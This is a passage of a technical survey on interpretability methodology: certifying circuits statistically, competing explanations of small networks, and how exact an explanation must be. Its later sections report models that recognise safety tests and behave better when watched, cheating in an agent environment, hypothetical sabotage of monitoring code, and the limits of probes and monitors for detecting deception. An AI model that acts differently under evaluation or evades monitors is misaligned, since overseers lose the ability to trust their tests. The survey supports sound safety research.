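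Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads, on indirect-object identification. In this task, a sentence names two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to complete it with the other. For example, "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed the bill to" should end with "Anna". In each test, Asiaee corrupted the prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the correct name's lost lead over the other name came back. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. With betting, Asiaee needed 102 to 118 tests per circuit to certify that average recovery was at least 0.90. With the simpler formula, three circuits needed nearly 2,000 tests and the other two needed more.

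By contrast, no explanation reached 0.90 in one of Asiaee's experiments on handwritten digits, where scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.69. The explanations were 12 simplified versions of a network, which Asiaee made by reducing a layer of 512 units to 64, 128 or 256 in four different ways. In each test, every retained unit had a 50% chance of taking its value from another image, in both the original and the simplified network. The score was the share of tests in which the two networks then predicted the same digit.

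The score of the best of these versions rose from 0.69 to 0.99 when each unit had only a 10% chance of being swapped, and 64 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 0.90. The 0.69 and 0.99 scores are both correct because they measure the same explanation under different conditions.

The explanation has to be final before the tests begin, as in a finite audit. A researcher who tests K circuits and reports the best one has to correct for the choice, for example by dividing α by K. Asiaee acknowledges that good statistics can't show whether a score measures the right thing.

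### The minimum cost of a certificate

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a claim about a mechanism needs. The paper defines a certificate as a rule for when to stop testing and accept the claim. A researcher who follows the rule must have a probability of at most α of accepting a false claim, whatever the network's real mechanism.

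The cost depends on how hard it is to tell the real mechanism θ from a rival mechanism θ′ for which the claim is false. Suppose the researcher can choose among several kinds of test and spends a share wₐ of the trials on kind a. Let Pₐ(θ) be the probabilities of that test's outcomes under θ. He and colleagues define

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ].

The KL divergence is the average evidence per trial against the rival. The minimum picks the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum picks the best mix of tests against it. (Strictly, the minimum also includes rivals at the very edge of making the claim false.)

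A certificate that is sure to succeed when the mechanism is θ needs at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials on average. The argument has three steps:

1. Under θ, the researcher eventually accepts the claim with probability 1. Under any rival θ′, this happens with probability at most α.
2. To separate a probability of 1 from one of at most α, the results must contain at least ln(1/α) of evidence, as measured by the KL divergence.
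3. Against the hardest rival, each trial supplies at most D* of evidence on average, so the number of trials is at least ln(1/α) divided by D*.

With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. He and colleagues also prove that a suitable procedure gets close to this minimum as α becomes small, even if the researcher knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand.

If D* is 0, no amount of testing helps. For example, tests of outputs alone can't distinguish a network that keeps a running parity from one that counts the 1s.

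### Why a wide margin can be expensive

He and colleagues apply the law to claims such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer". Each test is an interchange intervention on the outputs of a set of heads at the last token, and it succeeds if the model's output then favors the source prompt's answer. A set is sufficient if its success rate is above a threshold τ.

If the best set beats the threshold by a small gap Δ, then D* is approximately Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)). Dividing the gap by ten therefore makes the claim about a hundred times as expensive. For τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the exact formula gives:

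| True success rate of the best set | D* | Minimum average number of trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 94% | 0.0102 | 290 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

The size of the circuit doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose one pair of heads succeeds on 90.1% of prompts, and no other set of fewer than ten heads reaches 90%. The claim "fewer than ten heads are enough" is true by a wide margin, because two are enough. But if the pair's success rate were 0.2 points lower, the smallest sufficient set would jump from two heads to ten or more, and the claim would be false. Ruling out that small drop takes hundreds of thousands of trials, even though two is well below ten.

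The same thing happens with any quantity calculated by first selecting the best option and then reporting something else about it. He and colleagues prove this in detail for integrated information, which one theory identifies with consciousness. To calculate it, one finds the cut through a system that does the least damage per severed connection, then reports that cut's total damage. A tiny change in the system can cause a different cut to be selected, and the reported value then jumps.

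In a network of four units, the mechanism was moved towards such a jump. The claim "integrated information is above 0.5 bits" always held by a margin of at least 0.389 bits. But as the distance to the jump fell by a factor of 64, the minimum number of trials needed rose by a factor of about 4,000, from some 3,000 to 13 million.

Such requirements make it hard to plan how many trials to run when testing many claims. He and colleagues studied 1,199 true claims about circuits in a small language model at different points in its training. The 1% of claims that needed the most trials accounted for 54% of the minimum total. In theory, the share of claims left unresolved falls only as the inverse square root of the number of trials allowed per claim, so halving that share takes four times as many trials per claim.

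Accepting a circuit because its score on a sample is above the threshold avoids these drawbacks but leads to errors. In the GPT-2 family, He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. When they scored every candidate on the same prompts, at least one passed the threshold 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificate led to no false acceptances in 3,600 trials.

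### Live audits of 223 claims

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, a search produced candidate sets of heads, and a pilot estimated their success rates. Before the audit, the researchers registered 14 claims, the candidate sets for each and a predicted cost.

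Of the 224 audits, 223 were run, and these certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 live interventions per claim. Every certified set also beat its threshold on a separate sample. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

Two examples show how certification takes more interventions when the success rate is closer to the threshold. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, a set of heads for recalling capitals took 100 interventions to certify at a threshold of 90%. Its success rate on the separate sample was 97.3%, and the minimum average at that rate is about 75 interventions. In the smallest SmolLM2 model, the best set for the same task succeeded on 90.7% of prompts and took 14,093 interventions, compared with a minimum average of roughly 11,000.

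He and colleagues registered a claim only if the pilot, usually on 4,000 prompt pairs, had already put its success rate above the threshold, so the figure of 220 out of 223 doesn't mean that published claims about circuits are nearly always true. The audits show that claims which look true in a large pilot can get a proper guarantee with a predictable number of interventions. The search and the pilot took 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the certificates.

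Showing that a circuit is as small as possible takes much more testing than showing that it works. Finding one sufficient set of three heads establishes that at most three are needed. To show that two are too few, researchers must rule out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. In six of the 16 combinations, the two kinds of certificate together established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

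The guarantees assume that each test uses a new prompt pair, drawn independently from the population the claim describes. They cover swaps of head outputs at the last token and a readout that compares two answers. The certificate limits the risk of being wrong about the success rate, but a circuit certified at a 90% threshold may still fail on nearly one prompt in ten.

### The distance to a global guarantee

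Certifying more regions doesn't lead to a global guarantee in practice. The digit images have 784 pixels, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a region with a radius of 0.01 covers one-fiftieth of each pixel's range. Tiling the whole space would take 50⁷⁸⁴ regions, a number with more than 1,300 digits. Most of these regions would contain only visual noise, but nobody has described the rest precisely enough for a verification tool to check only those.

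Random testing does no better. Suppose the claim is that an explanation agrees with the model on all N equally likely prompts in a population. The hardest alternative to rule out is that they disagree on exactly one prompt, which each random test has only a 1/N chance of finding. With α at 0.05, ruling it out takes at least about 3N tests, three times as many as running every prompt once. Neither approach is feasible for the 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens.

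The two methods can be combined. If the 60 sentences with repeated names were a random sample from some source, the result for head 0.10 would imply, with 95% confidence, that the head's top token is certifiably stable around at least 95% of the source's sentences, for an ε of 0.0005. But if a planted password changes the head's behaviour, a random sample would almost never contain the password, and the small regions around ordinary sentences would not include it.

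## Checking whether a different explanation passes the same tests

A guarantee about one explanation doesn't rule out others. A certificate can show that a set of attention heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts, but a different set might also do so. If only one explanation can pass the tests, researchers call it identifiable, a term from statistics.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

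In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They used both of the usual methods for finding an explanation. One finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what each part computes. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that could hold its variables.

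Neither route led to a single explanation. In one XOR network, 85 different circuits gave the correct output for every input. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which made roughly 45,500 explanations in total. On the other route, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm fitted several places in it. Larger networks had more explanations.

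A hand-built example shows how one circuit can have several readings. Let h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, while h₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1. If any value above 0 counts as "true", h₁ means "a or b", h₂ means "a and b", and the output is "h₁ and not h₂". If 0 counts as "true" for h₁ instead, h₁ means "neither a nor b". The same choice exists for h₂, so the circuit has four readings.

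Other readings fail. For example, if h₁ counts as "true" only when its value is 2, both neurons mean "a and b". Both neurons are then false for the inputs 00 and 01, although these inputs need different outputs.

The four readings differ only in their labels, which is harmless. Different circuits are a bigger problem because they imply that different parts of the network matter.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

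Causal abstraction compares an algorithm with a network through a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be as complicated as anyone likes, nearly any algorithm passes every interchange intervention on nearly any network. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as they do for text.
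- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with at least one place per layer left over.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The map has to be reversible. It turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of those coordinates between runs, and the map's inverse turns the result back into activations. Sutter and colleagues construct it as follows:

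1. They assign one coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables.
2. They give every state that the layer can reach its own value in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole run it came from, and so the value of any variable in that run.
3. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs. The mixture identifies all those runs, which is enough information to work out what the algorithm would answer.
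4. They define the inverse so that it sends each mixture to some activations that make the network give that answer.

So the map runs the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output the map selects. The construction also needs numbers with unlimited digits. A 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values, far too few to give every possible prompt its own value.

The second assumption fails for the three-bit parity network that counts the 1s, because its gates have the same values on 110 and 101. No map from gate values can distinguish those inputs, so running parity still fails as an explanation of the network's internal steps.

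Suppose the network also has a hidden unit equal to 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, with no connection to the output. The network still computes parity the same way, but the new unit has a different value for each input, so the construction works. With 000 as the base and 101 as the source, running parity predicts that the swap will change the answer to 1. The map uses the extra unit to identify the source and translates the swap into gate values that give 1. With 110 as the source, it produces gate values that give 0. Every swap agrees with running parity, although the network still computes parity by counting.

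### Learned maps and random networks

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps. One of their tests was indirect-object identification, where the model has to pick the name that the sentence doesn't repeat. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second.

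The experiments used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complex enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

Complex maps also removed an apparent difference between layers in a small MLP that compares two pairs of inputs. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the coordinates, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers.

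One result counts against the learned maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its accuracy was low. The map had partly memorised the names, so test prompts should differ in content from the training prompts, not just be new. In the other experiments, though, the maps did work on held-out data, and Sutter and colleagues leave open why.

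### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes linear maps look more informative, and Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to agree but can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they may also compute part of the answer.

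Restricting the map can also hide real structure. Earlier research found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and a test that assumes the wrong shape could miss a variable encoded this way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against the map's complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this.

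Researchers reporting an interchange result therefore need to state which maps they allowed, along with the inputs, readout, interventions and permitted error. They should also report the score of the same search on a randomly initialised network.

### Two explanations of how networks multiply permutations

A dispute about small networks shows how hard it can be to choose between explanations even when researchers can test every input. Each network has a single hidden layer and learns to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five items. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

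Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Every permutation has a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of the combined permutation ab. On this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with each candidate answer c. The comparison is

score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

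where ρ gives a permutation's matrix, c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c equals ab.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They proposed that each neuron checks a simple fact, such as whether the combined permutation moves the item in place 5 to place 1. This happens if the first permutation to act moves the item to some place k and the second moves it from there to place 1.

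The neuron receives one number from each permutation, and the two cancel exactly when both involve the same k:

| Place k | Number from the permutation that moves place 5 to k | Number from the permutation that moves k to place 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

A nonzero sum means the fact is false. ReLU sets negative sums to 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect them. The 25 facts of this kind together identify the answer. The permutations that share such a fact form a coset, which gives the explanation its name.

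It is hard to tell the two explanations apart by looking at the model's outputs. With the plain 5 × 5 matrices of 0s and 1s, the trace counts the places on which ab and c agree, and this equals the number of facts that ab and c share. Stander and colleagues could therefore argue that much of the evidence for matrix multiplication, including its correlation with the logits, also fitted their explanation.

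Their best evidence came from interventions. Reversing the sign of both numbers left accuracy at 100%, as expected if the two numbers cancel, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron would respond to negative sums as well. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. The coset explanation predicts this improvement, and they argue that the matrix-multiplication explanation doesn't.

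### Turning the rival explanations into proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both earlier studies had missed. The matrices are present, but they act on a short list of learned vectors. For permutations of five items, one such list contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix only shuffles them. The permutation's coset determines where a given vector ends up, which explains why the neurons respond to cosets.

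They then tested the explanations by turning them into compact proofs of accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer leads the other answers in that network. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than the possible error, the real network must be right on that input.

The new explanation shortens the proof by using a symmetry. In the idealised network, the score of a candidate c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. For any input pair (a, b), this expression takes each of the 120 permutations as its value once as c varies, and it equals the "do nothing" permutation exactly when c is correct. The correct answer's lead over the other candidates is therefore the same for all 14,400 inputs, so one calculation covers them all. The program still has to bound how far the real network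 deviates from the idealised one.

The proofs ran three times faster than testing every input, and they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone without testing every input.

This result shows that the third explanation is more complete for many of these networks, by a measure that doesn't depend on taste. But a failed attempt at a proof doesn't make an explanation false, since someone else might find a better proof. More than half of the networks also fell short of the 95% guarantee. And there might be a fourth explanation that supports an equally good proof.

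Lan and colleagues describe this third study as reconciling the other two, but Wu and colleagues themselves claim only "a step towards unifying" them. The dispute undermines Stander and colleagues' claim that they had "completely" reverse engineered the networks. Their interventions were careful, but the next study still found structure they had missed.

### Changing the analysis instead of the model

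Researchers reached different conclusions in the dispute over permutations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the conclusion can change when only the settings of the analysis change. The study used one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, indirect-object identification. It varied seven choices, including the search objective, the kind of ablation, the score and the random seed, and took every option from published code.

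One search objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement specified whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of combinations, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Fixing a single choice for everyone helped only a little:

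| What stays the same | Pairs with different statements |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Score used to evaluate circuits | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time under the conditions in the last row, so the discovered circuits do carry some information. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible analyses produce it. No version of the statement met this threshold, including one with only two possible answers.

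The study shows how unreliable current practice can be, but not how many circuits would agree with the model exactly and still contradict one another. About a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half the examples, so a strict audit would have rejected them. At 5,000 connections or more, every circuit yielded the same statement, but so did every random circuit of that size.

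Mahale also argues that the circuits don't just describe one mechanism in different ways, because their errors were almost unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015. But circuits that get their correct answers in the same way can still have unrelated errors. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and fail on unrelated examples, they agree on about 90% of examples and have a kappa of 0.

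A second model, Pythia-160m, is next, under a plan that Mahale fixed in advance.

### Comparing models without writing down an explanation

If a network has many valid explanations, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work in the same way than to say what that way is. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, which distinguished sorting from counting in hand-coded models, works as follows:

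1. Take a circuit for the task in each model, and make variants of the model by changing components outside the circuit. The variants should share the original's mechanism.
2. Check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. "Closer" means that a linear function predicts one set from the other more accurately.
3. Repeat this in both directions. If a model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0. If it is closer only half the time, the test can't tell the models apart and the score is 1.

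With 20 comparisons, for example, a model's own variant might be closer in 15, which gives a score of 0.5.

Sun and Toneva applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models, regardless of model size. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is right, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

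That conclusion needs more evidence. Models in the same family share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their mechanisms differed. The test also depends on finding the circuit correctly, and Mahale's results show how much that can vary. Two smaller Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

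Sun and Toneva's definition also has the problem of arbitrary maps. Whether a network implements an explanation depends on which maps are allowed, and if every map is allowed, almost every network implements every explanation. Sun and Toneva accept this and define equivalence relative to a chosen class of maps. They also prove that similar activations guarantee similar mechanisms only if the explanation is specific enough. A vague explanation fits so many different networks that the guarantee becomes very weak.

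### Whether several correct explanations are a problem

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, illustrate this view. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a unique steering vector, and finds that vectors pointing in quite different directions work almost equally well. Someone who only wants a more polite chatbot can use any of them, but can't conclude from the effect alone that a particular direction is the model's own representation of politeness.

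The study also finds that extra assumptions, such as that only a few underlying factors are active at once, can restore uniqueness. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues instead for training models to be interpretable by design. Which training penalties would achieve this is an open question.

The pragmatic view is right that two explanations differ only in wording if they agree on every possible intervention, as with the relabelled XOR neurons. Agreement on the interventions in one particular test is much weaker evidence, because two circuits that both pass it may be backups for each other. If an explanation predicts interventions through a map, it must also correctly predict the effect of a change made to the network itself after the map is final, because the map could have been fitted to make earlier predictions come true.

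A claim about mechanism therefore needs an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value in the permutation networks was such an experiment, and it was more informative than another thousand correct outputs would have been. But researchers can only design such an experiment after they have thought of a rival explanation. Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate for a tiny XOR network, but for a language model, researchers can only show that an explanation is better than the alternatives they have tried.

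## Deciding how exact an explanation needs to be

Whether an explanation only needs to beat the known alternatives depends on what it is for. A researcher who wants to know why a model made one particular mistake can ignore most of the network, but showing that nothing is hidden in the model requires accounting for every part that could matter.

### Existence and absence

Suppose one researcher claims that a language model has a mechanism that recognises safety tests and sometimes changes the model's answers. Another claims that the model has no such mechanism.

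The existence claim needs only one well-tested case, such as a prompt on which the answer changes when the researcher removes the internal signal for "this is a test", but not when they remove other signals of similar strength. The rest of the network can stay unexplained. The absence claim covers every input and every part of the network, including parts nobody has noticed. A failed search supports it only if the search would probably have found the mechanism if it existed.

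A positive search result can therefore be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a concealed mechanism, and that a search finds such a mechanism 30% of the time when one exists and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when none does. A positive result raises the probability from 10% to 77%, but a negative result lowers it only to 7.3%. For a negative result to lower it to 0.1%, the search would have to miss fewer than about 1 mechanism in 110.

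Nobody knows how often current methods miss mechanisms that arise naturally in training. Researchers can measure how often the methods fail to find a hidden goal that colleagues have planted in a model, but planted goals may be easier to find than natural mechanisms.

Some claims that a model can't do something are easy to prove. In a language model that processes text from left to right, no word can affect the predictions at earlier positions for any input, because no connection carries information backwards. Concealed behaviour is harder to rule out because nobody can say in advance which connections would produce it or which input would trigger it.

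### The standard for each use

| Use | What the explanation has to get right | What it can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging one failure | The cause of that failure, as opposed to rival causes | Anything that makes no difference to the failure |
| Predicting behaviour | The output, within a stated error rate, on a random sample of the relevant inputs | The internal steps, while the source of inputs stays the same |
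| Editing the model | The intended change, and the absence of side effects on a declared domain | Behaviour outside that domain |
| Monitoring | The rates of detection and false alarms in realistic use | The reason the signal works |
| Ruling out concealed behaviour | Every input and every route to the behaviour | Only parts whose effect has a proven limit |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives a debugging example in which a model introduces a security hole into important monitoring code. Its developers need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, since sabotage would call for a much stronger response. The team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Even so, an explanation of one incident has to be better supported than its rivals. Developers can test it by predicting the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour,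 and then making that change.

Editing is more demanding because it requires showing that something is absent, such as a side effect. When Vigouroux and Sharkey made a model swap "np" and "pd", they could easily confirm the swap, but they could show only approximately, and for most tokens, that nothing else had changed. Someone who wants to delete a dangerous ability also has to show that no backup mechanism can supply it.

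Monitoring can work without an explanation. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct, but the probe is still useful if a slower, more accurate check follows it.

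Both rates have to be measured on realistic inputs. Google DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by recognising open admissions such as "I should lie now" but still miss strategic deception.

Testing behaviour alone can't rule out concealment if the model acts differently during tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on two of Anthropic's models in an environment where they often cheated. When the prompt began by describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one environment. But if a model behaves this way, a random sample of its behaviour in tests can put an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests.

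### Full understanding as a long-term goal

Leo Gao argued in 2025 that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully, partly because outward behaviour may not distinguish between important hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

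Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. If developers know why a safety method works, the method is more likely to keep working, or they may at least notice before it fails.

Gao accepts that "full understanding" has no fully satisfactory definition. (ARC has proposed one, based on how much surprise an explanation leaves.) But AI capabilities have improved quickly without an agreed definition of general intelligence, and Gao thinks interpretability can likewise advance by using increasingly strict metrics. For example, the 2022 circuit for indirect-object identification had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't explain the MLPs. Circuits in weight-sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex.

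Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, because the newer models were trained to be sparse. Gao hopes better metrics will eventually lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model. Patterns that recur in it might make the next model easier to interpret. Stricter metrics also create an incentive problem, since a researcher can work harder and get a result that looks no more impressive than an older one. Gao's solution is for the field to value rigour more.

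A commenter on Gao's post objected to the goal of full understanding. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, the person would have to hold all of the model's detail in mind. Even if they could take as long as they needed over each question, answering perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. A weaker goal is to give answers that are more robust than those from other methods. The commenter was once more optimistic about this goal, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads (attention heads that push against the right answer) make it hard to achieve in practice.

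An exact explanation has to account for the whole model, but nobody has to understand all of it. In their compact proofs for Max-of-4, Gross and colleagues bounded the effects of the leftover matrices without explaining what was in them. Such bounds quickly become too loose to be useful, so understanding the whole model is harder to avoid for a large language model than for a small one.

The commenter still wants researchers to pursue most of these projects, partly because the projects seem more likely to apply to future systems. The disagreement is mostly about whether to promise full understanding.

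### Results on proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging research by proxy tasks. These are tasks on today's models that give measurable feedback and track progress towards a larger goal, such as making sure future models don't act differently in tests.

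The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the activations that represented this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had spent far more effort on them.

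Lindsey's team did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The result is strong evidence that the original tests had missed something. But the 8% figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and could have had side effects. Google DeepMind's team calls separating such side effects from the real effect a core difficulty of this kind of work.

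The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also led it to proxy tasks. In 2024 it spent months making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features. The scores rose, but nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would make possible.

Trying the autoencoders on tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but mostly they didn't. The autoencoders did help discover things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal, but the team decided to put less effort into them.

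The team wants researchers to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks, too, instead of by approximation error. That standard is sensible for debugging or monitoring but too weak for a guarantee, because success on a task is evidence from a finite set of cases. The team accepts this limit. It considers interpretability good at giving qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, so it chooses uses that don't depend on high-confidence explanations.

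Neel Nanda, a member of the team, doubts that any current approach can reliably detect deception in a superintelligent system. He roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He argues that current tools miss things and that there is no ground truth for measuring how much they miss. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part, but he isn't sure. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to hide its computations from the tools.

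Nanda applies the same standard to methods that only look at inputs and outputs, and thinks they fail it too. He suggests combining imperfect defences that fail in different cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same actions. An internal monitor can therefore add a lot of safety even if it is no more accurate than an external one. He allows that a breakthrough, perhaps by AI systems doing the research, could change his forecast.

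*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticises this approach from the other side. It distinguishes two ways of judging research, by how much it adds to understanding and by how much it improves a chosen metric. Working with a model's internals takes more time and effort than changing the prompt or the training data. If both kinds of research compete on the same metric, work on internals survives only when it beats the simpler methods, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works.

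The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a method from May 2026 that trains a language model to translate another model's activations into text. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe structure that isn't there. The essay concludes that the method fails as an account of mechanism and could also fail as a safety monitor.

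Google DeepMind's team partly answers this by proposing that understanding can itself be the proxy task. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. In another, researchers tested the claim that a single direction controls refusals by predicting that removing it would make the model comply with harmful requests.

But the essay is right about the incentive. Suppose an accurate circuit for refusals is a worse monitor than a simple probe. A team that needs a monitor should use the probe, but the probe's better performance isn't evidence that the circuit is wrong. Some critics also argue that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so demanding results within ten years may discourage the most important discoveries. Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress comes from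 more modest work.

### Exact claims on limited domains

Somani proposes a goal between these two positions. On this view, interpretability should make models debuggable, in three steps:

1. Find the mechanism responsible for a behaviour, and search a declared domain for cases where the behaviour occurs without the mechanism or the mechanism operates without the behaviour.
2. Change the mechanism so that the unwanted behaviour disappears throughout the domain and nothing else in the domain changes.
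3. Prove that the changed model meets a stated requirement on every input in the domain.

Somani describes the resulting explanations as "partial, local, and plural, but they are exact where they apply". More than one explanation may be correct, and none has to cover the whole model. Somani compares this to software engineering, where nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine never reads memory it shouldn't.

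This standard suits editing especially well, because a search for counterexamples can reveal side effects and backup routes that an average would hide. The model Somani rebuilt had such a backup route.

Proofs are much less suited to concealed behaviour, because a proof does not cover triggers outside its domain. A requirement such as "the model never produces a harmful token" also needs a definition of harm that a solver can check, and whether a reply is harmful usually depends on its meaning as a whole. Somani rejects global safety proofs as a goal for frontier models, arguing that no existing or foreseeable technique could check all their inputs.

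### The compression objection

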